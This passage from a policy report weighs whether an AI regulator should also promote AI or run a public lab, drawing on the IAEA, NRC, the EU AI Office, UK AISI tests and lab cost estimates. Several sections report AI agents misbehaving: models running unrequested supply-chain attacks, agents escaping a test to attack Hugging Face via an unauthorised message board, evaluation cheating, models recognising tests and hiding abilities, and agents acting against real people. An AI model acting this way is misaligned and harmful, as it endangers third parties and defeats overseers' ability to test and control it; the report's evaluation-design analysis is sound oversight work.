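Carrigan also looked beyond the famous failures, using scores that the White House budget office gave federal programmes under President George W. Bush for how well they achieved their goals. He combined these scores for 144 agencies. The 38 agencies that mixed regulation with other work averaged 47.9 out of 100, while the other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all, averaged 56.9. A gap this large would appear by chance less than 2 percent of the time if there were no real difference between the two groups. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's budget and political leaning.

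Agencies that mix regulation with other work do seem to perform worse, but their scores fit the multitask theory poorly. If these agencies neglected regulation for more visible work, their regulatory programmes should have scored much lower than their other programmes. Instead, the regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. Mixed agencies were mediocre at both kinds of work, which looks more like confusion about priorities, or the difficulty of managing a complicated organisation, than a systematic bias against safety.

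The scores are an imperfect measure of performance. Agencies with more conservative views scored higher under Bush's budget office. The difference between an agency about as liberal as the Labor Department and one about as conservative as the Interior Department was 11 points, more than the whole gap between mixed and single-purpose agencies. The scores also measured whether a programme met its stated goals, so a regulator with lenient goals could score well. Many of the 38 agencies combined regulation with something other than promotion, such as awarding grants, so the comparison is only partly about agencies that both promote and regulate.

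Carrigan reasonably concludes from his numbers that mixing roles often does some harm, but that splitting them can be worse if the tasks need close coordination. The numbers are a mild reason to prefer an AI regulator with no other job, but not evidence that one that also promotes the technology is bound to fail.

### Nearly 70 years of promotion and inspection at the IAEA

The IAEA has had two roles since it opened in 1957. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful use of atomic energy. It also runs safeguards, which are inspections to check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

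The IAEA's worst known failure was in Iraq, where it missed a secret weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991, mainly because inspectors normally went only to sites that Iraq had declared. States later agreed to a protocol giving inspectors wider access, and the IAEA kept its roles as both promoter and inspector. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the agency took the matter to the UN Security Council. It also reported Iran to the Council in 2006. An agency that always put promotion first would probably have avoided both confrontations.

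The multitask theory can explain why the combination has done so little visible harm. At the IAEA, promotion and inspection partly support each other. States let inspectors in because they want nuclear technology, and suppliers are more willing to sell to states that accept inspection. Inspectors can also weigh and count nuclear material, so their performance is easier to judge than the performance of someone trying to prevent a rare accident. The IAEA also assigns the two jobs to different departments.

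An AI agency would have only some of these advantages. A body that counted chips or measured computing might resemble the IAEA, since it could offer access to AI in exchange for inspection and would have something definite to check. A body that decided whether a frontier model was safe to release would be much more like the AEC. Its safety staff would often rely on judgement, and every month they took would delay the product its other staff were promoting. The IAEA also doesn't build reactors for profit or license anyone else's, so it is a poor precedent for an authority that would run its own AI lab and approve the results.

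### A separate regulator under orders to go faster

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been independent of nuclear power's promoters for 50 years when, on 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to reform it. The order required the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to consider, along with safety, the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security. It also called for staff cuts and a complete revision of the regulations, with the final rules due by November 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a public reason.

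Pressure came from Congress as well as Trump. Congress had passed a bipartisan law in 2024 that required the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

In the worked example, these changes raise the credit for quick approvals but not the credit for safety. They also add a penalty, because a commissioner who resists may lose the job. The 1974 split is still in force, and the commission still has no duty to build or sell reactors, but the president has brought back much of the conflict the split was meant to remove.

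The commission has become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming after about 18 months, though they had scheduled 27. That review began a year before the order, so the order can explain only part of the improvement. A faster review is not necessarily worse, since the staff may have dropped work that did nothing for safety. Accident records cannot show whether safety has suffered until companies have built and run the new reactors, which will take many years.

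Separation still had the advantage of making changes to the regulator's priorities visible. Trump had to publish an order and dismiss a commissioner to change them, while the head of a combined agency might have done so through a private conversation. That visibility protects people only if Congress, the courts or voters are willing to object.

The bills in Congress would leave an AI regulator open to the same pressure. The three-agency plan would too, because its member states would share the lab's profits.

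### The EU AI Office

The EU already has a body that is meant to both regulate and promote AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office within its digital policy department by a decision of 24 January 2024. Under that decision, the Office is meant to help enforce the EU's AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It is also meant to support faster development and use of trustworthy AI, to make Europe's economy more competitive.

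The Office has one unit for AI safety, another for regulation, and others that support research and innovation. They all answer to the same director and, above that, the same commissioner. This is the weakest form of separation, although MMS shows that units within an agency can still be quite independent if they have different staff and locations.

Suppose a European start-up trains a model on a public supercomputer with help from the Office's innovation staff. The safety staff then find that the model might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. If they demand a delay, they damage a project that their colleagues have been presenting as a European success. They would have no such worry about an American company's model. If the dual mandate weakens regulation, then, the Office should be more lenient with companies it has supported than with others. Political pressure would probably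 produce a different pattern. A threat of American tariffs, for example, might make the Office lenient with American companies, and it would have the same effect on a regulator that did no promotional work.

The Office's record is still too short to test either idea. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. During the first year the Office relied mainly on cooperation and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed but Meta did not, having refused. By early December the Commission had held its full powers for about four months, and a serious investigation of a frontier model could easily take longer.

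The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would therefore be hard to blame any lenient enforcement on a lack of legal authority, though a shortage of technical staff might still explain it.

### Better evidence than a list of disasters

The four cases are weak evidence partly because of how they became famous. Suppose there are 20 agencies with dual mandates and 20 without, and two in each group preside over a disaster, so dual mandates make no difference. Investigators find an obvious conflict of interest at the two failed agencies with dual mandates, and the government splits them, but investigators blame something else for the other two disasters. Anyone who studies only the breakups will conclude that dual mandates cause disasters.

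What happened after each split is also hard to interpret. The reforms came just after a disaster or years of criticism, when politicians were paying unusual attention to safety. Governments usually wrote new rules at the same time, and companies had their own reasons to be more careful. Even without reform, the years after a rare disaster are likely to look better than the year it happened.

The 2026 merger of the offshore bureaus may be more informative than the 2011 split, because it did not follow a disaster. Researchers could compare, before and after the merger, how often inspectors visited rigs, how many violations they found per visit, and how quickly they ordered repairs. These events are common enough to reveal a change within a few years. Researchers would have to allow for the increase in drilling, perhaps by comparing American inspections with those in another country that kept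 its safety regulator separate. If inspections weakened in the United States but not elsewhere, the merger would be one plausible cause, and a president who wanted more oil would be another.

A government could test whether promoting AI affects a regulator's judgement before any accident happens. It could give the same test results to two groups of equally qualified evaluators, one from a department that promotes AI and one from a body that doesn't, and ask each which models it would hold back. If the group from the promoting department consistently approved more models, something about its position would be affecting its judgement. The experiment would probably underestimate the problem, because the evaluators wouldn't be under pressure from a minister.

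The AI Office could provide evidence from real decisions if the Commission published enough detail about them. An outside panel could recheck a random sample of the Office's safety findings without knowing which developers it had supported. The dual mandate would look fairly harmless if the panel disagreed with the Office equally often about supported and unsupported developers. But the Commission would have a strong reason to move enforcement elsewhere if the Office's mistakes mostly favoured the companies it had helped.

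## Can a regulator judge systems it does not build?

An outside panel could recheck the EU AI Office's safety findings only if its members could recognise a dangerous model themselves. The American consultants of 1946 doubted that inspectors who did no research could know enough for this kind of work. Their doubt is still the best argument for letting a regulator build AI, or at least giving it a public lab to learn from.

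A regulator needs skilled staff, access to models before release, enough computing power to test them properly, and tests hard enough to tell the best models apart. A public lab would help with some of these much more than others.

### What outsiders have found so far

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds no frontier models, but it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the company released it in September 2026. In one set of simulations, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack without being asked to in 29.2 percent of runs. Such an attack reaches victims through software they rely on. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI may already have known about this tendency, but the British government did not have to rely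 on the company's account of it.

A later test measured how well Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into a well-defended company. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from SpecterOps, a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An earlier network, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to defeat in April, was small and weakly defended. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network had stronger defences and no deliberate way in, so a model had to find a weakness the designers had not planted. The model started with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take control of the company's research systems.

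GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a UK cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

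Real companies are harder to attack in some ways than Zero Energy, the simulated company in UK AISI's test, which had no human defenders. The models also ran without cyber safeguards, and a configuration error gave them an easier start than the institute had intended. But better tools or a bigger budget might have improved their performance. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

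Testing whether a model can break into a computer system is more useful for stopping a release than for approving one. A successful break-in shows the regulator that the model is capable of it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. A developer's own tests have the same weakness, and so would a public lab's.

Outsiders can also work out what went wrong after an incident. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, studied the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying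 mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. It presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the agents' reasoning, so the investigation is better evidence of what outsiders can do with good access than without it.

### Hiring people who could work for a developer

None of these testers had to train a frontier model, but they needed people whom a developer might have hired. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI has £66 million a year, priority access to computing, and better pay than the rest of the civil service. Between October 2023 and February 2024, it recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers.

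UK AISI's staff do research as well as run tests, and this has probably spared the institute the recruitment problem that the 1946 consultants feared. They have, for example, written open-source software for testing models and studied how to detect models that hide their abilities. This counts against the consultants' claim that only an agency that builds things can recruit well.

A public lab might attract even more people, and some might later move to the regulator. At first, however, it would compete with the regulator for the same small group of experts, many of whom would probably rather build a frontier model than test one.

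A government can pay specialists more without founding a lab. Germany's federally funded bodies usually can't pay their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up the country's new AI testing institute as a state-owned limited company with an exemption from that rule. The German innovation agency SPRIND already has this legal form and can decide to pay more when it has compelling reasons.

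### Getting the model before release

A public lab would help the regulator least with access to other developers' models. The regulator could follow the training of the lab's own model from beginning to end, and might learn what to ask other developers, but it would still need a legal right or OpenAI's consent to examine a model that OpenAI planned to release next month.

UK AISI relies on developers' consent for access to their models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. By early September Anthropic had withheld a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations.

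On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

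The policy lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. When Bloomberg asked how long that access would last, he said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

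Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". He wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. A British law could press a reluctant company by making access for testing a condition of selling its models in Britain. The law would be less effective if the US government opposed that access, because an American company forced to choose between the two governments might give up British sales for a while. An American regulator would not have this problem with American companies.

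A British public lab would at least give ministers a model that no foreign government could withhold. But they could not use tests of that model to determine what an American model could do to a British hospital's network.

### Paying for longer tests

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, but low-budget tests can be badly misleading. UK AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

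The Zero Energy results show how large the error can be. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. In February, UK AISI had based its estimate of progress in cyber skills on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That limit would have stopped the median run after about 3 percent of the tokens it needed. Even the fastest run, which cost about $50, probably used more than 20 million. A regulator that kept the old limit would probably have recorded all 12 successes as failures.

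Twelve median runs cost about $2,000 in total. A regulator would have to test many models for many dangers, but it would need only a small fraction of a public lab's chips. It could rent them or, like UK AISI, get priority on existing computers. If it shared the lab's chips, its tests might have to wait for the lab's own training runs.

### Tests that the best models have not already passed

Testers also struggle to keep their tests hard enough. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR said its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. A model that passes nearly every available task would get similar results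 whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 200.

UK AISI has had similar trouble. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were scoring close to 100 percent on some of its cyber tests. The institute spent five months preparing a new test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The test still distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, and running times distinguished the Astra models from each other. But the test cannot show whether either Astra model could defeat a much harder network.

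Some tests still leave room for models to improve. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, describes challenges that involve finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 percent. Neither solved any in the group rated above hard. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for a model.

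A model can also get a misleading score. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. In April it reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite precautions. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

A public lab would help the regulator, because its engineers could watch new abilities appear during training and tell the regulator what to test next. But building models doesn't make anyone reliably good at testing them. OpenAI has trained many frontier models, and its agents still escaped from its own test. UK AISI, which has trained none, had a similar failure. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute's agents used internet access to take action against real people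 during a cyber evaluation. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October.

### Borrowing expertise without merging with a lab

Germany plans to follow the British model, with a testing institute that has no regulatory powers. Its National Security Council approved the institute in June 2026. Industry groups wanted it kept apart from regulators, because developers are more willing to share secrets with scientists than with officials who might punish them. For now, though, the institute operates within two regulators, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, which has a central role in enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany.

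Pralle and colleagues explain that this might worry a developer because the Federal Network Agency could use information the developer had shared voluntarily with the institute to ask the European Commission to take action. They suggest that the institute might give regulators only general findings that do not identify a developer.

This would protect the institute's access, but the regulator could lose the information it most needs. If the institute found that one company's unreleased model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could warn the regulator about chemical risks from frontier models but not say which model to stop. An exception for urgent dangers would solve that problem but give developers a reason to be secretive again. Compulsory access would mostly avoid this, because companies would have to provide their models even if they disliked what the institute did with its findings.

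The SAFE draft and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both favour embedding evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators can see more than an institute that receives a finished model, because they can look at early versions and ask engineers about odd results. Developers already share some inside information voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have given non-public tools and details of their safeguards to UK AISI. In September Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

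Evaluators may come to depend on the developer they evaluate. If the company has invited them in, they know that a harsh report might end their access. A law could require the company to admit evaluators, but it couldn't stop them from gradually adopting the assumptions of the engineers they work beside. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or so would help, although they would have to learn new systems each time.

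Research centres that the American government funds but does not run directly could provide more independent testing. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, includes a proposal to give such centres a role under Trump's executive order on frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the order's classified tests, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. Under the proposal, centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would run the tests and report whether a model exceeded each threshold, fell below it or gave an unclear result, but the NSA's director would still make the final decision. The work would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

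These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so a developer could not tempt them with future business. They would depend instead on the Defense Department, which is under orders to adopt AI faster. Because the tests would be classified, few outside scientists could check whether that dependence had affected the results. The centres would also need their tests ready long before a model arrived, because the order gives them only 30 days of early access and Zero Energy took five months to prepare.

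A cheaper option is secondment, in which someone works for another organisation for a fixed period and then returns. An engineer from a developer could spend a year with the regulator and teach its staff how companies currently train models. But she would have a conflict of interest, because she would be going back to the company and might own shares in it. The regulator could keep her away from her employer's models, but rival companies would be reluctant to let her see theirs. Her safest role would be helping to design tests, though she would later return to a company that had to pass them.

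The regulator could instead send its own staff to a developer. They would learn a great deal, but the developer might offer them permanent jobs at several times the salary. Even those who stayed with the regulator might be gentler with a company they hoped to join. A rule against joining a developer for two years after leaving the regulator would reduce that temptation, but it would put off some good applicants. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 to let experts transfer between their testing institutes, which avoids the conflict of interest with developers but brings in no knowledge from inside the companies. There is little published evidence on how well these exchanges work for AI.

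### A blind comparison

Outside testers have found important problems, but nobody knows how many they missed. A government could find out by having several teams examine the same model without seeing one another's results. A referee would plant 20 faults, such as a tendency to disobey instructions in certain situations, in a copy of the model. The developer's own testers, embedded evaluators and outside testers would then each submit a list of faults. The referee would count the planted faults each team found and its false alarms, because a team could find every planted fault by reporting hundreds of suspected ones.

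Suppose the developer's team found 15 of the faults and the outside testers found eight. The developer's team would have had both better access and more experience of building models, so the gap alone would not show that a regulator needs a lab. The referee should therefore include another outside team with the same access as the developer. If that team found 14, access would explain most of the gap, and the regulator would mainly need stronger legal rights. If it found only nine, experience would matter much more.

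Adding a team of engineers who had trained frontier models at other companies could test that explanation. If they also did well with full access, the regulator would have good reason to hire or borrow such people. It might also want a public lab where its own staff could gain the same experience. If they did no better than the other outsiders, the developer's advantage would probably come from knowing that particular model, which a public lab could not teach.

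UK AISI has already run a contest roughly like this to compare ten methods of detecting models that hide their abilities. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the teams could also examine a real model shortly before its release and give their sealed findings to the referee. A year later, the referee would compare those findings with the faults that users and investigators had discovered.

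## Would a public lab reduce the danger or add to it?

A public lab could stay fairly small if it only gave a regulator's staff practice in training models. Most people who propose one want it to do more, and their aims vary widely. A leading lab would try to build the most capable AI in the world. A follower lab would stay some months behind the leaders and make models for public services, scientists and small companies. A safety lab would study how to keep AI reliable and under control, and would sell nothing.

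The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed a leading lab, while the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described is a safety lab. The most detailed European plan, *Building CERN for AI*, is harder to classify. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", and the think tank Centre for Future Generations published this blueprint for one in early 2025. The institution would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research into trustworthy AI, and the rest on large models, applications and hardware. At first it would be mostly a follower and a safety lab. But the think tank also wants it to be able to advance the frontier "one day", so a parliament that voted for a follower might be paying for a leading lab a few years later.

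### What each kind would cost

In 2024, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative wanted $15 billion or more for its lab. Fifteen billion dollars is about 2 percent of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The comparison is a little unfair to the lab, because those companies build data centres to serve millions of customers as well as to train frontier models, but the lab would still have to buy chips in the same market.

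The Initiative said that to stay at the frontier, the lab would need five to ten times as much money each year as the year before, unless someone found much more efficient designs. At the lower rate, $15 billion in 2024 becomes $75 billion in 2025, $375 billion in 2026 and almost $1.9 trillion in 2027. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI later wanted "several hundred billion dollars", which is close to the 2026 figure. A group of rich states could perhaps find $300 billion once, but it is hard to imagine them finding five times as much the following year.

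The assumed growth rate is probably too high. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* reports that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, $15 billion in 2024 becomes about $86 billion in 2026. Even with this slower growth, a leading lab would soon be too expensive for most governments. Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. These estimates may not all include the same costs, since one data centre can be used for several training runs.

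The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed CERN for AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Spending would continue after that, because AI chips last only about four years on average. A follower or a safety lab could manage with much less. The UK AI Security Institute, which does some of the work of a safety lab, has a far smaller budget.

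| Lab or institute | Cost | Compared with the four companies' plans for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | About 0.01 percent |
| CERN, the physics laboratory | $1.2 billion a year, according to the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative | About 0.2 percent |
| Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI | €30–35 billion over three years | Under 2 percent for each year |
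| Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's lab (2024) | At least $15 billion to start | About 2 percent |
| Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's lab | "Several hundred billion dollars" | About 41 percent if it cost $300 billion |

### How close a follower could get

A public lab can save money by letting other developers go first. Some developers publish open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and use them to run or modify the model. A public lab could adapt one of these models to its country's languages, laws and hospitals.

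Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into a single index. The gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. *Open-weight models*, also from Epoch AI, reports longer lags on some individual tests, including six to seven months for cyber skills in October and about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Developers may tune their models to the best-known tests, in which case the longer figures would be more accurate.

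A model as good as last spring's best would usually be enough for a tax office. It would also be a useful backup. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June, a country with its own model of this kind could have moved some of its work to it. But a lab seven months behind would be much less useful to a regulator trying to judge a model that comes out next month.

A follower that adapted a free model would have little worth stealing. It would also hardly worsen the race, because companies would have little reason to skip safety tests to stay ahead of last year's technology. But it would depend on the companies that publish the models. The highest-scoring open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A European lab that built on it would replace some dependence on American companies with dependence on a Chinese one, which could stop publishing models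 at any time. The lab would also inherit any faults or hidden behaviour in the model.

### What governments have built so far

Public labs that train their own models may be much further behind than four months. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. It was roughly as capable as the Llama 3 models that Meta had released in 2024. The wider Swiss AI Initiative had roughly 20 million Swiss francs in grants, plus time on a public supercomputer. The developers published the model, its code and its training data, which included text in more than 1,000 languages, so outsiders can study how Apertus was made, which is impossible with a commercial model.

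The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about a sixteenth of the 10^26 at which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start to apply.

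Europe plans to have far more computing power than this. The EU's InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Each gigafactory should have about 100,000 advanced chips. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a data centre of that size could in theory repeat the training of Apertus in about 18 hours, but only if one team used all the chips. A gigafactory that divided its chips among hundreds of start-ups and universities would support a lot of useful work, but not the training of a frontier model.

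The EU's existing AI factories are much smaller. The Centre for Future Generations notes that each can spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 chips. OpenAI and others were by then installing the same chips in clusters of over 100,000.

The Commission also has a programme called RAISE, which gives scientists access to AI resources and began as a €107 million pilot. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE could grow into the research hub of a CERN for AI. But the Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that Europe needs a single pan-European research centre, and that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of this.

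President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. It connects the US Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. The department announced more than $320 million for related work the next month and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Genesis therefore makes the government a bigger partner and customer of the private labs, which is almost the opposite of creating an independent public lab.

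None of these governments set out to overtake the leading companies, so their projects are weak evidence about whether a leading public lab could succeed. The projects do suggest that governments find it easier to pay for computers than to give one team most of them for a year.

### Another competitor

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. A can stop for six weeks to improve safety and still be well ahead. Now suppose a well-funded public lab catches up until it is only a month behind A. The same six-week delay would put A two weeks behind the lab, so A has a reason to carry on. By catching up, the lab has made the race worse, even if its own safety work is excellent.

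The lab's directors could promise to wait whenever a competitor waited, and a lab without shareholders could keep that promise more easily than a company could. But the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's lab would have investors to repay. Worryingly, the Initiative also accepts in its plan that the new organisation might one day relax its rules against losing control of AI, or even release a superintelligence on purpose, because somebody else might release a more dangerous one. A private company could use the same argument to justify racing.

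The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative hopes that an ethical mission would attract the best researchers, as OpenAI once attracted people from DeepMind and Anthropic later attracted them from OpenAI. This is a fair point about recruitment, but OpenAI and Anthropic both became leading competitors in the race their founders had worried about.

Competition may have some benefits for safety. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson write in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that companies can look for faults in one another's systems, or publish safety research to appear more responsible. The paper considers what would happen if all the Western projects merged into one. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also slow the companies down.

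The effect on the race with China is less clear. If the merged project pooled everyone's chips, it could build a larger lead, which would give it time to pause. But China might merge its own projects in response or try harder to steal the American models. The politicians who created the project to beat China might also struggle to explain why it should stop.

The merger argument supports a public lab only if the lab replaces private ones. Guerreschi's 2023 proposal would have replaced them, but the 2024 version offered partner companies permanent access to the lab's technology, which would help them move faster too.

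MacAskill accepts that his international project would speed up AI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those that would otherwise happen. He wants the project to get far enough ahead that it can slow down at the most dangerous moments.

Belfield's figures allow a rough estimate of how early an unusually large training run would arrive. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10^29 was possible by 2030. That is growth of about 3.7 times a year. At this rate, a run three times as large as normal would arrive about ten months early, and one ten times as large about 21 months early.

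If nobody else reacted, the project could spend those months on safety. But if it chose the smaller increase and China brought its own programme forward by eight months, the project would gain only two months of lead, and everyone else would have ten months less to prepare for the technology.

### Who would control a successful lab

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Fewer experts outside the project could recognise misconduct than if there were several projects. A single project could also keep its best system for itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs or lose customers. Its leaders might even train the system to be secretly loyal to them.

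Governments could design the project to reduce this danger. They could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a project with enormous power could ignore them. A company, by contrast, loses income as soon as it stops serving the public, whatever the rules are.

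A public lab that worked alongside private ones would spread power more widely in some respects. It would give governments an alternative to a dominant company, and scientists could use it without that company's permission. But the effect depends on who owns the lab. An American public lab would give advanced AI to a government that already has the world's most powerful armed forces, whereas a lab owned by a group of medium-sized states would do less to help anyone dominate others.

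MacAskill proposes that the United States and eight other founding countries, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, own the project jointly. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. The founders' leaders would also have access to switches to shut down the project's data centres if the American government tried to seize them.

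### Protecting the models

Theft matters most for a leading lab, because a copy of its model would be worth more than anyone else's. One large project has fewer security systems to defend than several small ones, and more money to spend on each. But Forethought points out that some weaknesses multiply as a project adds people and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than the companies it replaced. Foreign governments would also have a stronger reason to attack it, perhaps before its defences were ready.

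Under MacAskill's plan, the project would encrypt its models and give each founding country a part of the data, if technically feasible. Two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock a model. This should protect models in storage, but the founders would still need to trust the equipment that runs a model in use.

The CERN for AI blueprint divides research by how sensitive it is. Outside universities and companies could join the less sensitive programmes, but work that might help an attacker would mostly stay with in-house teams in a secure building. The lab would publish its weaker models, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and let customers use the most dangerous only through its own servers. These restrictions would take away some of the openness that would attract scientists to a public lab.

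### Hiring and buying quickly enough

Governments usually hire slowly and pay less than AI companies. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs public supercomputers, started work just ten months after the Commission proposed it. But auditors later found that it had missed a recruitment target, adding only 21 people for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and a shortage of specialists.

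The Centre for Future Generations thinks a CERN for AI could use the same legal form and avoid this problem, because EU law would let it set its own salaries. EuroHPC and similar bodies chose stricter hiring rules than they had to. The blueprint would also give research directors their own budgets and freedom to choose staff, after three months of defending their plans before experts. Only about one programme in ten would need to succeed, which is sensible for risky research but would require politicians to tolerate the other nine failing. Each programme would last five to seven years, which is a long time in a field that went from GPT-3 to GPT-5 between 2020 and 2025.

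Large international science projects can be even slower. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative cites ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that many countries are building in France, as a precedent for its lab. In 2024 ITER's managers announced that research would start in 2034, nine years after their previous date for first operation. Fusion research can tolerate such a delay, but an AI lab meant to be among the leaders would have fallen behind by the time it opened.

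### The simpler case for a safety lab

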